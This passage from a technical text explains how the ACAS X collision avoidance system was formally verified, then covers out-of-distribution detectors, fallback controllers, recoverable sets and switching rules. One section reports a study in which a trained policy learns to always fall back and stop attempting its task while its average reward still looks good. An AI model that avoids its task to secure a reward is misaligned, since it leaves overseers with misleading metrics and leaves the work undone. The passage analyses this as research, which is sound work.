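In flight, the software estimates the current state from its sensors and finds each advisory's score by multilinear interpolation. It sometimes corrects the scores with *online scores*, such as when the ground is close or the other aircraft also carries ACAS X. It then issues the advisory with the best score.

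### Working out where an advisory is safe

For *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked with the development team on a version called run 13. No system can prevent every collision, because two aircraft may already be too close to avoid each other. The researchers therefore worked out a *safe region* for each advisory. From any relative position and speed in this region, a pilot who follows the advisory cannot have a near mid-air collision.

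The derivation is in a companion paper by Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. It follows the slowest response that the advisory permits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both aircraft fly level and head-on, 20,500 ft apart, and that the gap closes at 800 ft per second. The ownship's pilot receives the advisory to climb at 1,500 ft per minute, which is 25 ft per second. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at no less than a quarter of gravity, about 8.05 ft/s². The aircraft reaches the required climb rate after 3.1 seconds, and from then on its height gain after t seconds is at least

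25t − 25²/(2 × 8.05) = 25t − 39 ft.

The intruder comes within 500 ft horizontally after 25 seconds, when the ownship has climbed at least 586 ft. The required separation is 100 ft, so the advisory is safe if the intruder starts less than 486 ft above the ownship. A steeper climb only increases the separation from such an intruder. An intruder that starts higher is outside the safe region, because the advisory sets no upper limit on the climb and the ownship could climb into the intruder.

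A delay in the pilot's response makes the region smaller. In the model, the pilot may accelerate the wrong way during the delay at up to a third of gravity. After 3 seconds at that acceleration, the ownship has lost 48 ft and is descending at 32 ft per second, and the limit falls from 486 ft to about 200 ft. "Clear of conflict" counts as safe only if some advisory would still be safe one second later.

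### The machine-checked proof

Jeannin and colleagues then proved with a computer program, the theorem prover KeYmaera, that advisories chosen in this way prevent near mid-air collisions. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which uses the proof as a test case, condenses the theorem to a form like this:

(start ∧ safe) → [((new advisory; ?safe ∪ no change); pilot; motion)*] no collision.

The part in square brackets describes the encounter as a loop. The system either issues a new advisory that passes the safety test or leaves the old one in place (the symbol ∪ marks the choice). The pilot then picks any acceleration that complies with the advisory, and both aircraft move according to their equations of motion. The star means the loop can repeat any number of times. According to the theorem, if the encounter begins in a safe region, no run of the loop contains a near mid-air collision.

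The researchers wrote the safety test in two forms. The first refers to every future moment of the flight, which suits the proof but is slow to evaluate. The second describes the region's boundary with a few parabolas and straight lines, so a computer can test a state with simple arithmetic. KeYmaera also checked that the two forms are equivalent. Neither form depends on the scores in the table, so engineers can reuse the regions for later versions of ACAS X.

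### Comparing the proof with every grid point

The grid of run 13 has seven variables.

| Variable | Levels |
|---|---|
| Direction of the relative horizontal motion | 187 |
| Speed of the relative horizontal motion | 37 |
| Horizontal distance | 101 |
| Ownship's vertical speed | 25 |
| Intruder's vertical speed | 25 |
| Difference in height | 45 |
| Current advisory and whether the pilot appears to follow it | 33 |

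Multiplying the numbers of levels gives 648,591,384,375 grid points. ACAS X combines two smaller tables, with 698,819 and 38,053,125 points, instead of storing a separate entry for each grid point. The levels are closer together where the danger is greater. For example, the levels for height difference are 50 ft apart between −400 ft and 400 ft, but the last two are 4,000 ft apart.

At each grid point, the researchers tested whether the table's best advisory was safe and, if not, whether another advisory would have been. They ran the test twice, once assuming the pilot responds after 3 seconds and once assuming an immediate response.

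| Result | 3-second delay | No delay |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, or no advisory would be safe | 633,430,949,641 (97.7%) | 632,951,653,646 (97.6%) |
| Counterexamples, where another advisory would be safer | 15,160,434,734 (2.3%) | 15,639,730,729 (2.4%) |

The first row counts grid points where the advisory is safe together with those where no advisory is safe, so 97.7% is not the share of safe grid points. This grouping probably explains why there are fewer counterexamples with the delay. A slower response can't make an advisory safer, but it can leave a grid point with no safe advisory, which moves it from the second row to the first.

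The 2.3% is not a collision rate either. Each grid point counts once, however rarely an aircraft reaches that state, and the grid has extra points in dangerous areas. A grid point also counts as a counterexample if just one possible pilot response ends in a near mid-air collision. In one published case, the pilot climbs harder for 3 seconds before obeying "do not climb". In the model, the pilot follows the same advisory forever, whereas ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its advice a second later. Jeannin and colleagues note that it would do so in many of their counterexamples.

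Other assumptions make the model more favourable than real flight. The system receives the exact positions and speeds of both aircraft. The intruder keeps a constant velocity, and the ownship does not turn or change its horizontal speed. There is only one intruder, and it has no collision avoidance system. The pilot always complies, and the comparison used a response time of 3 seconds, although the ACAS X specification allows 5 for most advisories. The comparison also left out the online scores and one recently added advisory for encounters with several aircraft.

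### A counterexample that changed the design

One counterexample from the run without delay begins with the ownship climbing at 3,000 ft per minute. The intruder, 4,000 ft ahead and 1,200 ft higher, is descending at the same rate. The horizontal gap closes at 180 ft per second.

If both pilots carry on, the aircraft pass through the same altitude after 12 seconds, while they are still 1,840 ft apart. When they come within 500 ft horizontally, after 19.4 seconds, the ownship is 744 ft above the intruder. But the table's advisory is "do not climb". The ownship levels off after 6.2 seconds, having gained 155 ft, and the intruder descends towards it. After 19.4 seconds, the intruder is about 70 ft above the ownship, which is a near mid-air collision that would not have happened without the advisory.

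Jeannin and colleagues inspected the table and found that a major cause of the faulty advice was an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet horizontally. The development team began improving the parts of the system that estimate this time. Testing each score separately would probably not have revealed the fault, because the advice would be reasonable if the aircraft met at a different time.

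In other counterexamples, the table gives no advisory when it should. In one, an intruder is 150 ft away horizontally and 1,000 ft above, descending at 3,000 ft per minute towards an ownship in level flight. An immediate advisory to descend would avoid the near mid-air collision. If the system waits one second and the pilot climbs during that second, even the strongest descent advisory comes too late.

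### The best advisory can appear only between grid points

An aircraft is almost never exactly at a grid point. Between two neighbouring points, interpolation can select an advisory that is best at neither, as these invented scores show.

| Advisory | First corner | Halfway | Second corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 8 |

If the first corner has weight w, the scores are 10w for advisory A, 10(1 − w) for B and 8 for C. C is best when w is between 0.2 and 0.8, which is 60% of the distance between the corners. A check of only the grid points would test A at one corner and B at the other but never C.

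Jeannin and colleagues left this gap open but proposed a way to close it. For each cell, engineers check whether any advisory is unsafe somewhere in the cell and has the best score somewhere in it. If not, the cell is safe under the model. Otherwise, they flag the cell and either sample points in it or split it into smaller cells and repeat the check. Some flagged cells will be harmless, because the states where the advisory is unsafe may not overlap with those where it scores best.

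Proving that an unsafe advisory is never best anywhere in a cell is harder. The researchers reported a method that converts this problem into a series of simpler convex optimisation problems. One test of this kind looks for a fixed mixture of the other advisories that scores higher at every corner. If C scored 4 at both corners instead of 8, an equal mixture of A and B would beat it with 5 at each. The mixture would also beat C at every interpolated point between the corners. At each point, A or B must score at least as high as the mixture, so C could never be best.

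When all corners of a cell have the same best advisory, that advisory is best throughout the cell because the interpolation weights are non-negative. Jeannin and colleagues say that checking the corners is enough in this case, but an advisory that is safe at the corners can still be unsafe between them because the boundary of the safe region is curved. Suppose the ownship is descending at 3,000 ft per minute and receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 ft per minute, with a level intruder 220 ft below and a closing speed of 180 ft per second. With an immediate response, the formulas give a safe result at horizontal distances of 0 ft and 3,000 ft, but a near mid-air collision at 1,000 ft. A designer who checks only the corners therefore also has to show that the cells are small enough to rule out such cases.

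The researchers also discussed building the safe regions into ACAS X by using them in the optimisation, as an additional online score, or as a check that replaces an unsafe advisory in flight.

### Replacing the table with a neural network

ACAS Xu, the variant for unmanned aircraft, issues instructions to turn and needs a larger table. Even after engineers thinned it by a factor of 180, the table held scores for five actions in 120 million states and took up more than 2 GB. That is a problem for certified aircraft computers with little memory. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues trained a neural network with about 600,000 parameters to reproduce the scores, which reduced the storage a thousandfold.

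Mean squared error treats all deviations in the scores alike, but in many states the best two advisories have nearly equal scores, and a small error can reverse their order. The researchers therefore penalised errors more heavily if they made the best advisory look worse or another one look better. A network trained this way reproduced 90–94% of the table's turning advisories, compared with 72–74% for a network trained with mean squared error.

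The network was tested in more than 1.5 million simulated encounters, each weighted by how likely it is. The results are rates per encounter, whereas the 2.3% figure is a percentage of grid points.

| Event | Original table | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | 0.0155% | 0.0127% |
| At least one alert | 55.5% | 53.1% |
| Reversal of an advisory | 0.74% | 0.69% |

Julian and colleagues suggest that the network performs better than the table it copies because its output varies smoothly with the state, whereas their table used the nearest grid point. They did not test the network against a version of the table with multilinear interpolation, which would also vary smoothly. The simulated encounters also focus on near misses, so the network's lower alert rate might not hold in ordinary traffic.

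### Verifying the network together with the aircraft

Simulations cover only a finite number of encounters, and a neural network has no grid points at which to check it. Julian and Kochenderfer addressed this with two open-source systems, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS. Both are simplified versions of early ACAS X prototypes, so results from them do not certify the real system.

The method divides the states into small cells. For each cell, the verification program Reluval finds every advisory the network could issue anywhere inside it. The researchers then assume that any of these advisories may occur at any point in the cell and compute all the cells the aircraft could reach one second later. They repeat this step until the set of reachable cells stops changing or includes a near mid-air collision. Because the calculation includes more possibilities than can occur, a safe result proves safety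 under the assumed motion, but an unsafe result may be a false alarm. Unlike the 2015 comparison, this check covers every state in a cell and follows changes in advice over time.

The VerticalCAS proof used 653,600 cells and took about 5.5 hours of processor time. With an intruder in level flight and a pilot who responds immediately, it guarantees at least 390 ft of vertical separation when the aircraft meet horizontally. Allowing the ownship's acceleration to vary more reduces the guaranteed separation. With a variation of 5 ft/s² either way, it is 101 ft, just above the limit, and with 6 ft/s² the proof fails.

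A 3-second pilot delay also made near mid-air collisions reachable. For example, the network advises a descent while the pilot is still obeying an earlier advisory to climb. The ownship passes above the intruder, so the network switches to a climb just as the pilot starts to descend. Limiting the system to one reversal of its advice made the proof hold again. The network's individual scores had not changed, so the fault was in how its advice interacted with the delay.

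HorizontalCAS was harder to verify, taking 74.1 million cells and 227 hours of processor time even though both aircraft flew at fixed speeds. The first proof guaranteed 1,046 ft of separation, but only if the intruder flew exactly straight and the ownship turned at exactly the prescribed rates. The researchers then trained new networks that alert more often, which remained safe when the turn rates varied by 0.2° per second. The researchers could not prove safety with position errors of up to 5% of the distance, or when the intruder was as fast as the ownship and could chase it.

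### Later proofs and present use

The 2015 proof assumes that the intruder never manoeuvres. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) removes this assumption by treating the encounter as a game in which each aircraft makes its own decisions. It proves that the ownship has a winning strategy, one that avoids a collision whatever the intruder does within the model. Proving that such a strategy exists does not establish that the advisories in the table follow it.

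The percentages from 2015 describe a development version. The first standard for ACAS Xa, the variant for large passenger aircraft, followed in October 2018. According to Unmanned Airspace's *Eurocae, RTCA agencies update minimum standards for airborne collision avoidance*, a 2023 update included changes that engineers had proposed while first implementing the system. Someone would have to repeat the comparison to get figures for a current table.

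The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) now requires turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kg or may carry more than 19 passengers to have either ACAS Xa or the older system. The rule does not apply to unmanned aircraft.

In the United States, debate about ACAS X has centred on the January 2025 collision between an airliner and an army helicopter over the Potomac River, which killed 67 people. At low altitude, both TCAS and ACAS Xa suppress instructions to climb or descend. FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance* reports testimony from the FAA's programme manager that either system would therefore have given the airliner's crew only a traffic alert. A prototype of ACAS Xr, the helicopter variant, would have alerted the helicopter's crew 73 seconds before the collision. Even a complete check of the table would not have found this limitation,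 because the suppression rule overrides the table's advice.

The US National Transportation Safety Board has recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on new aircraft that must now carry TCAS, and require existing ones to be retrofitted. It also wants the FAA to study whether the systems could give instructions at lower altitudes. In November 2026, US lawmakers agreed in principle to a related requirement for equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. UA.News' *US lawmakers agree to require air traffic data equipment* (2026) reports that Congress still had to approve the agreement.

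## Detecting an out-of-distribution state and switching to a fallback controller

The proofs and checks so far rely on assumptions about the state or the plant that can fail while the controller is running. The system therefore needs a detector that recognises when they fail and a fallback controller that can take over in time. The interpolation weights are not a dependable warning, even though they are readily available because the controller computes them at every step.

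### Why the weights give no dependable warning

Suppose the process reaches 90 °C, ten degrees above the highest trained temperature, at a heat load of 30 kW. Three common rules give the results below. Each rule gives equal weight to the two trained states at a given temperature.

| Rule | Each weight at 60 °C | Each weight at 80 °C | Opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear extrapolation | −0.25 | 0.75 | 80% |
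| Clamping to the grid edge | 0 | 0.5 | 60% |
| Inverse squared distance | 0.083 | 0.417 | 53% |

All three are plausible valve openings, but with linear extrapolation, two negative weights show that the state is outside the grid. Clamping removes this sign because it replaces the measured state with the nearest grid point, 80 °C and 30 kW. Inverse-distance weights don't show it either, because they are positive everywhere. With inverse-distance weighting, the opening is 53% at both 80 °C and 90 °C and 51% at 100 °C, so the valve starts to close as the process overheats.

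In the last step of the calculation, the controller divides the kernel weights by their total, so they no longer show whether the state is far from the trained ones. With a bandwidth of half a cell, the total is 1.47 at the centre of the grid, 0.75 at 90 °C and 0.01 at 110 °C. A designer who uses kernels should log this total, because it roughly measures how many trained states lie nearby. But it depends only on the coordinates, so it is the same for a clean and a fouled heat exchanger.

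### Different ways to be out of distribution

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes three cases, using the example of a program that recognises traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the *operational design domain* of a car built for Europe, meaning the conditions in which its makers must show it is safe. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training data may contain too few examples of it. The program may also fail to learn a sign because of how engineers configured the training.

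For the valve, the equivalents are a heat load of 60 kW, a liquid that boils between two trained temperatures, and a neural network that reproduces the table badly in one cell. The designer can address the first by forbidding the load, the second by training at more states, and the third by improving the network.

When an exchanger fouls, the right opening can change even though the readings stay the same. This is the opposite of the *covariate shift* that Hodge and colleagues describe, in which the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same.

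### What four kinds of detector measure and miss

The table shows four detectors applied to the valve at 30 kW. Distances are in grid steps, and the prediction errors are calculated with the linear plant model from the section on proofs.

| Detector | 70 °C, clean | 90 °C, clean | 70 °C, cooling reduced by a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hull membership | Inside | Outside | Inside |
| Distance to the nearest trained state | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
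| Disagreement between models | Probably low | Probably high | Probably low |
| Prediction error after one step | 0 °C | 0 °C if the model still holds | 1.2 °C |

Testing *hull membership* requires only a range check if the trained states form a full grid. If they are scattered, a small linear program can check whether any interpolation weights reproduce the measured state. This test misses gaps inside the hull, such as the puddle without data in the experiment by Fonteneau and colleagues. Even without gaps, the error bounds inside the hull can be too wide to be useful.

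With many variables, the hull can also be too strict. If each of eight variables independently stays within its trained range 95% of the time, all eight do so only 66% of the time. The detector would then raise an alarm on at least a third of the steps, and possibly more, because the hull can be smaller than the box formed by those ranges.

*Distance to the data* can reveal a gap inside the hull, but the trained states alone are a poor reference. The centre of the valve's cell is exactly as far from its nearest trained state as the point at 90 °C. A better reference is the set of all states the controller visited in successful tests, including those between the grid points. In high dimensions, though, most points tend to be about equally far apart.

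*Model disagreement* requires several separately trained models. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) uses it in a controller that sets the generators, batteries, capacitor banks and transformer taps in simulated local electricity grids. The controller has several *critics*, neural networks that each predict a probability distribution for the total future reward.

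Suppose one critic predicts a total of 8, 10 or 12 with equal probability, and another predicts 12, 14 or 16. The variance within each prediction is about 2.7 and comes from ordinary randomness, such as passing clouds. Pairing the two critics' values in order and averaging each pair gives 10, 12 and 14. Every value differs from its pair's average by 2, so the disagreement is 2² = 4. More training data can reduce the disagreement but not the ordinary randomness. A designer could also train several tables for the valve and compare the openings they give, but if all the tables come from the same faulty simulator, they may all give the same wrong opening.

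*Prediction error* is the difference between the measured next state and the one a plant model predicts. At 70 °C and 30 kW, the model predicts a constant temperature, but if fouling has reduced cooling by a fifth, the temperature rises by 1.2 °C in one step. The error persists after feedback has steadied the fouled process at 75 °C, because the model describes a clean exchanger and predicts that the half-open valve will cool the process by 1.5 °C per step.

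This detector works only after an action has had its effect, and it can't reveal fouling while the valve is shut. Noise also limits it. If the random component of each prediction error has a standard deviation of 1 °C, a single error of 1.5 °C is unremarkable. Averaging 16 independent errors reduces the standard deviation to 0.25 °C, which makes the fault obvious but can delay the alarm by up to 16 steps.

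Zhang compared disagreement among critics with four methods based on distance or density. One measure was the probability that a random out-of-distribution episode scores higher than a random normal one. Disagreement reached 0.986 with eleven critics and 0.971 with seven, while the other methods ranged from 0.967 to 0.977, so the difference was small.

The methods differed much more in how well their scores reflected harm. Disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the loss of reward, while the correlations for the other methods were slightly negative. For the added penalty from breaking network limits, the correlation was 0.46 for disagreement and at most 0.11 for the others. Distance may therefore be enough to recognise an unfamiliar state, but disagreement is a better indicator of whether the unfamiliarity is harmful.

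Zhang's test scenarios changed measurements, loads, prices and solar output but not the physical network, although the paper lists ageing cables and transformers among the causes of distribution shift. The results are therefore not evidence that disagreement would reveal a fouled exchanger. For the valve, a designer should use both a detector that checks the coordinates and one that checks prediction errors.

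### Calibrating the threshold

Switching to a fallback controller requires a threshold on the detector's score. Zhang sets this threshold using states held out of training. At each state, Zhang compares the learned policy with a reference policy on long-run reward and on *constraint cost*, a penalty for voltages and line loads outside their limits. Zhang keeps the *critical* states, where the learned policy is worse by more than a chosen tolerance. In the final tests, the gap had to exceed the tolerance by a factor of three.

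The designer then chooses a *miss rate*, the share of critical states that may fall below the threshold. With 200 critical states and a miss rate of 10%, the threshold lies just above the 20 lowest scores. In operation, the fallback takes over whenever the score reaches the threshold. The fallback minimises operating cost for the present period by solving an optimisation problem within the modelled limits of the network and its devices. Zhang tested it on separate episodes.

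| Chosen miss rate | Episodes with fallback | Excess constraint cost removed in critical states |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.8% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 61.5% | 88.0% |

Doubling the miss rate reduced the number of fallbacks by about a fifth but also reduced the improvement by 6 percentage points. At the 10% setting, the fallback also removed 90.7% of the reward gap.

The miss rate doesn't limit how often the controller falls back in harmless states, so a designer has to measure false alarms on normal operation separately. The 10% miss rate also holds by construction only for the calibration states, which Zhang made by altering the daily profiles of load, solar output and price, and it can differ for other kinds of shift. Scores from separately trained models aren't comparable, so each newly trained model needs its own threshold.

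Some detectors output a probability of harm instead of a score. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) trained a model to predict whether a robot's planned movement would cause a collision. Adding a calibration term to the training reduced the average gap between predicted and observed collision rates from 0.14 to 0.04, while the model's ability to rank movements by risk hardly changed. Calibration matters more for a fixed rule such as "reject any movement with a collision risk above 5%" than for Zhang's threshold, which depends only on the order of the scores.

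A threshold chosen to catch 90% of collisions on one dataset missed 14% on another. The published miss rates may be unreliable, because the table gives 88% for random scores, which should miss about 10% with a threshold set this way. Zhong and colleagues also warn that calibration can fail in a new building or under different lighting.

### Switching while the fallback can still recover

*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) describes the *Simplex architecture*, a standard way to use an unverified controller. When a monitor predicts a loss of safety, it switches to a certified backup controller. The unverified controller can be a neural network or an interpolated table, because the safety argument depends on the monitor and the backup.

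The argument holds only if the switch happens while the state is still in the *recoverable set*, the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system within its limits. Suppose the valve process must not exceed 85 °C, the load stays at 40 kW, and the fallback opens the valve by 5 percentage points per step. The table gives the highest temperature, rounded down, at which the fallback can still keep the process within this limit.

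| Valve opening at the switch | Clean exchanger | Cooling reduced by a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60.0 °C | 49.8 °C |
| 20% | 70.7 °C | 61.6 °C |
| 30% | 78.5 °C | 71.0 °C |
| 40% | 83.2 °C | 78.0 °C |

A simple alarm at 80 °C would be early enough with the valve at 40% on a clean exchanger but far too late with the valve at 20%, where the temperature would peak above 94 °C. The table also shows that fouling makes the recoverable set smaller. Because fouling may be the reason for the switch, the designer can't calculate the set only for a healthy plant.

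Before each step, the monitor should check that the learned action leads to a state from which the fallback can recover. Suppose the process is at 76 °C and the learned policy would leave the valve at 30%. The next temperature would be 79.5 °C, but the fallback can recover only from 78.5 °C or below. The monitor must therefore switch at 76 °C, even though the process is still nine degrees below its 85 °C limit. The temperature then peaks at 82.5 °C.

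Zhong and colleagues apply the same rule to robots. Each part of a movement the robot carries out must end in a state where a tested braking manoeuvre is still possible. Checking only the next step for collisions could let the robot move towards a wall so fast that no later action could prevent a crash.

This check has to run at every step, even when the out-of-distribution detector raises no alarm, because the policy can output a bad action at a familiar state and the detector can flag an unfamiliar state too late for recovery. Either a failed check or an alarm should be enough to trigger the fallback.

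### Delay, rapid switching and returning control

Every step between the fault and the switch shrinks the recoverable set. With the valve at 30% and a load of 40 kW, the temperature rises by 3.5 °C per step. If detection and switching take two steps, the process must be no hotter than 71.5 °C when the fault appears, compared with 78.5 °C for an immediate switch. The 16 steps of averaging in the earlier example would be much too slow, so the designer needs a fast check for large prediction errors and a slower one for small, persistent errors.

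In the robot study, a full decision took a median of 590 milliseconds on the robot's own computer, while the safety check took 14 milliseconds. At an illustrative speed of 1 m/s, the robot moves 59 cm during a full decision and 1.4 cm during a safety check. Using a nearby server reduced the median decision time to 165 milliseconds. If a decision takes longer than 300 milliseconds, the robot stops waiting and uses a movement proposed on its own computer that passes the safety check. Zhong and colleagues report that this happened in 0.4% of decisions, but they also report that the slowest 1% took at least 310 milliseconds, so the true share must be at least 1%.

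If a detector's score stays close to a single threshold, noise can cause a switch between controllers at every step. Zhang's rule allows this because it compares only the present score with the threshold. Rapid switching wears out equipment and can make a plant unstable even if each controller stabilizes it on its own. For example, alternating very quickly between K₁ and K₂ from the section on proofs has almost the same effect as using their average, under which disturbances grow.

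Requiring the fallback to keep control for a minimum time after it takes over solves this problem. In the example, a minimum of 5.3 units of time makes disturbances shrink over every full cycle, however long the learned policy runs in between. The minimum should apply only to the fallback, because a switch from the learned policy to the fallback must never be delayed.

Before the learned policy takes over again, the detector score should stay below a second, lower threshold for a set number of steps, the state should be well inside the recoverable set, and prediction errors should be back to normal. A fallback can return a fouled process to 70 °C, where the state resembles the training data even though the exchanger is still dirty. Without the check on prediction errors, the learned policy would take over and the process would warm up again. For faults that need a repair, a person should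 confirm the repair before the handover. At the handover, the learned policy should start from the valve's actual position.

### Choosing a fallback

| Fallback | For the cooling process | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Safe stop | Turn off the heat source and open the valve fully | Ends production, and may itself be dangerous |
| Conventional controller | Set the opening from the temperature with tested gains | Less efficient, and may rely on the same faulty sensor |
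| Online optimisation | Calculate the best opening from a plant model at each step | Only as good as the model |
| Human takeover | An operator sets the valve | Slow |
| Plan from a foundation model | A large pretrained model proposes a sequence of actions | Slow, and needs an independent check |

If engineers already have a conventional controller that works over a wider range than the learned policy, it is usually the best first choice of fallback. But it can fail for the same reason as the policy. With cooling reduced by half, a fully open valve removes only 37.5 kW, so at a load of 40 kW no controller that acts only on the valve can stop the temperature from rising. The fallback must also be able to reduce the heat load.

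Online optimisation can handle many limits at once, as in Zhang's work on electricity grids. But Zhang's version plans only one period, so it could empty a battery that the grid will need later. The cheapest-action policy in Srinivasa and Bhatia's chiller study failed in this way. Planning over more periods helps, but it makes the fallback more dependent on forecasts and slower to compute.

A human operator can recognise situations that no designer foresaw, but needs time to understand them. Suppose each step of the valve process lasts ten seconds. At 40 kW with the valve at 30%, the temperature rises by 21 °C in the minute the operator might take to respond. An automatic fallback therefore has to bring the process to a state it can hold until a person takes over.

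A *foundation model* is a large model trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. In the robot study, some of the proposed movements come from vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. A separate program with no learned parts rejects movements that violate the robot's geometry, joint limits or braking distance. When the researchers ran the first proposal without this check, the robot collided in 18% of simulated episodes. Decisions take more than half a second, so such plans are better suited to getting a stopped robot moving again than to handling an emergency.

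### When stopping is dangerous

"Stop" has to be defined for each plant, and an aircraft in flight can't stop. At 30 kW, the process heats up by 6 °C per step with the cooling valve closed and by 3 °C per step with the valve held at 20%.

*Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated robot arms that had to abandon a task they had already begun. An ordinary policy started a prohibited task, and then a policy trained to suppress that task took over. Some of the suppression policies never turned on a stove when they controlled the robot from the start, but turned it on in every episode when they took over halfway. In another task, some avoided placing a bottle, as intended, but dropped it.

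Liu and colleagues trained a policy to keep the arm still and the gripper unchanged at states throughout the prohibited task. They also kept training it on the original actions for permitted tasks. After a takeover, the original policy completed the prohibited task in 99.7% of episodes, and the new policy did so in 1.3%. Physical incidents such as dropped objects fell from 12.1% to zero. Without the training on permitted tasks, the policy could no longer perform those tasks.

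They had first tested a scripted hold for each task and excluded the tasks where it did not work. The results therefore support holding an object only where holding is known to be safe. The results also show that a designer must test a fallback from the states in which it will take over, including halfway through an operation.

### A four-step ladder and its cost

A system can also have several fallbacks and try them in order. In the design by Zhong and colleagues, a robot that finds no acceptable movement goes through four steps:

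1. It stops with a braking manoeuvre that engineers have checked in advance.
2. It reverses to the last state where it had an acceptable movement.
3. It plans again with more proposals, more variety and a shorter time horizon.
4. It asks a person to take over by remote control.

The robot starts with the fastest and best-tested response and leaves slower decisions until it is standing still. This order depends on the rule that braking must always remain possible.

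The researchers recommend reporting the *fallback frequency* alongside the collision rate, because a robot that constantly stops would rarely collide but would also do little work. They tested each version of the system in 600 simulated episodes.

| Version | Task success | Collision | Stuck | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal, no check | 54% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| Simple one-step collision check | 53% | 11% | 14% | 6% |
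| Full check, including braking | 55% | 4% | 17% | 11% |
| Full check and learned ranking | 62% | 3% | 9% | 8% |
| Full check and random choice | 31% | 7% | 22% | 12% |

The full check prevented most collisions, but the robot got stuck more often. Ranking the acceptable movements with a learned model improved success and reduced the need for fallback. The 7-point gain in success over the full check alone is statistically significant, but the 1-point reduction in collisions is too small to be reliable evidence that ranking prevents them. Some collisions remained because the check relies on an imperfect model of the robot and its surroundings. The researchers work for a robotics company and have not tested the system on a real robot.

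The fallback rate can also help operators detect changes in a running plant. If the valve controller falls back in 1% of hours at first and in 10% a year later, the plant or its load has probably changed. Records from the fallback hours can help retrain the policy.

### How a fixed reward leads to too much or too little fallback

A designer can also let the policy learn when to fall back by giving a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and an intermediate value c for fallback. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found this scheme fragile in tests in SafeMaze, where a small neural network has 50 steps to get through a maze. The network can also take an open passage to a safe square, which counts as fallback. Hitting a wall or running out of steps is an error.

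| Fixed reward for fallback | Result of training |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Fallback falls towards zero |
| 0.2 | Some success, but progress soon stops |
| 0.3 or more | The policy always falls back |

If solving the maze gives a reward of 1 and failing gives 0, a fallback with reward c gives a higher expected reward than an attempt whenever the chance of success is below c. Suppose an untrained policy succeeds 15% of the time but could reach 60% with practice. With c = 0.3, falling back gives a higher expected reward at the start, so the policy attempts the maze less and less often and never gets the practice. With c = 0.1, attempting the maze gives a higher expected reward even at the initial 15% success rate.

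It is then difficult to train the policy away from the extreme. Standard training changes the policy in proportion to the gradient of the expected reward, p_S + c p_F, where p_S and p_F are the probabilities of success and fallback. Arora and colleagues prove that this gradient shrinks towards zero as the probability of any one outcome approaches one. If a policy almost always falls back, training therefore does almost nothing to make it attempt the task again.

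Their remedy is to maximise

(1 − c) log p_S + c log(1 − p_E),

where p_E is the probability of an error. Suppose p_S rises from 1% to 2% at the expense of fallback, with c = 0.4. The expected reward increases by only 0.006, but the new objective increases by 0.42, because the logarithm depends on the relative change. In the maze, training with this objective gave more successes and fewer errors than adjusting the fallback reward during training.

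The method still needs some successes to learn from. If the chance of success is 1% and the program makes 16 attempts at a maze, there is an 85% chance that all of them fail, and the maze then gives no direct signal about how to succeed. For a physical plant, a separately calibrated threshold is also easier to inspect than a fallback decision inside a neural network. SafeMaze is most useful as a warning to designers who add a fallback reward to an existing training program. They should track success, fallback and error separately, because the average reward can look good even when a policy has stopped attempting its task.

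### A policy wrapper that keeps the fallback's guarantee

Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko propose a wrapper that needs no further training and chooses at each step between a learned policy and a fallback. It uses the policy's critic, which here estimates the total future reward from the present state. The wrapper stores a reference value, initially the critic's estimate for the starting state. If the estimate for the present state exceeds the reference by at least a fixed amount ν, the wrapper uses the learned policy and raises the reference to that estimate. Otherwise, it normally uses the fallback, but still uses the learned policy with a probability that decreases over time. By default, it uses only the fallback once the system has reached its goal.

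Malaniya and colleagues prove that if the fallback brings the system to its goal with at least a certain probability, so does the wrapper. The proof makes three assumptions:

- The fallback achieves this probability from every starting state.
- The critic's value has an upper limit.
- The probabilities of the extra chances have a finite sum.

The last two assumptions ensure that the learned policy eventually stops acting. If the critic's value starts at −100, can't exceed 0 and must rise by at least 5 each time the learned policy qualifies to act, the policy can qualify at most 20 times. If the probability of giving it an extra chance to act starts at 1 and falls by 10% per step, the expected number of extra chances is at most 10. After that, only the fallback acts, and by the first assumption it can reach the goal from wherever the learned policy has left the system.

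In practice, the first assumption is the hardest to meet. With cooling reduced by half and a load of 40 kW, no fallback that only moves the valve meets it. The guarantee also does not cover limits on the way to the goal. The valve process could exceed 85 °C, return to 70 °C and still satisfy the guarantee. A critic may also overestimate the value of an unfamiliar state and so select the learned policy where the fallback would be safer. Malaniya and colleagues state that the wrapper does not detect or prevent violations of limits, so a plant with such limits still needs a check of the recoverable set.

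### Blending with a safe controller instead of switching

A controller can also average the learned and safe actions, with weights that depend on the state. This avoids sudden jumps, but whether it works as a fallback depends on the weights.

Zhang and Capel (2020), in *LEOC*, combine a conventional linear controller G with a learned policy H:

π(x) = r(x)G(x) + (1 − r(x))H(x), with r(x) = 1/(1 + d(x))².

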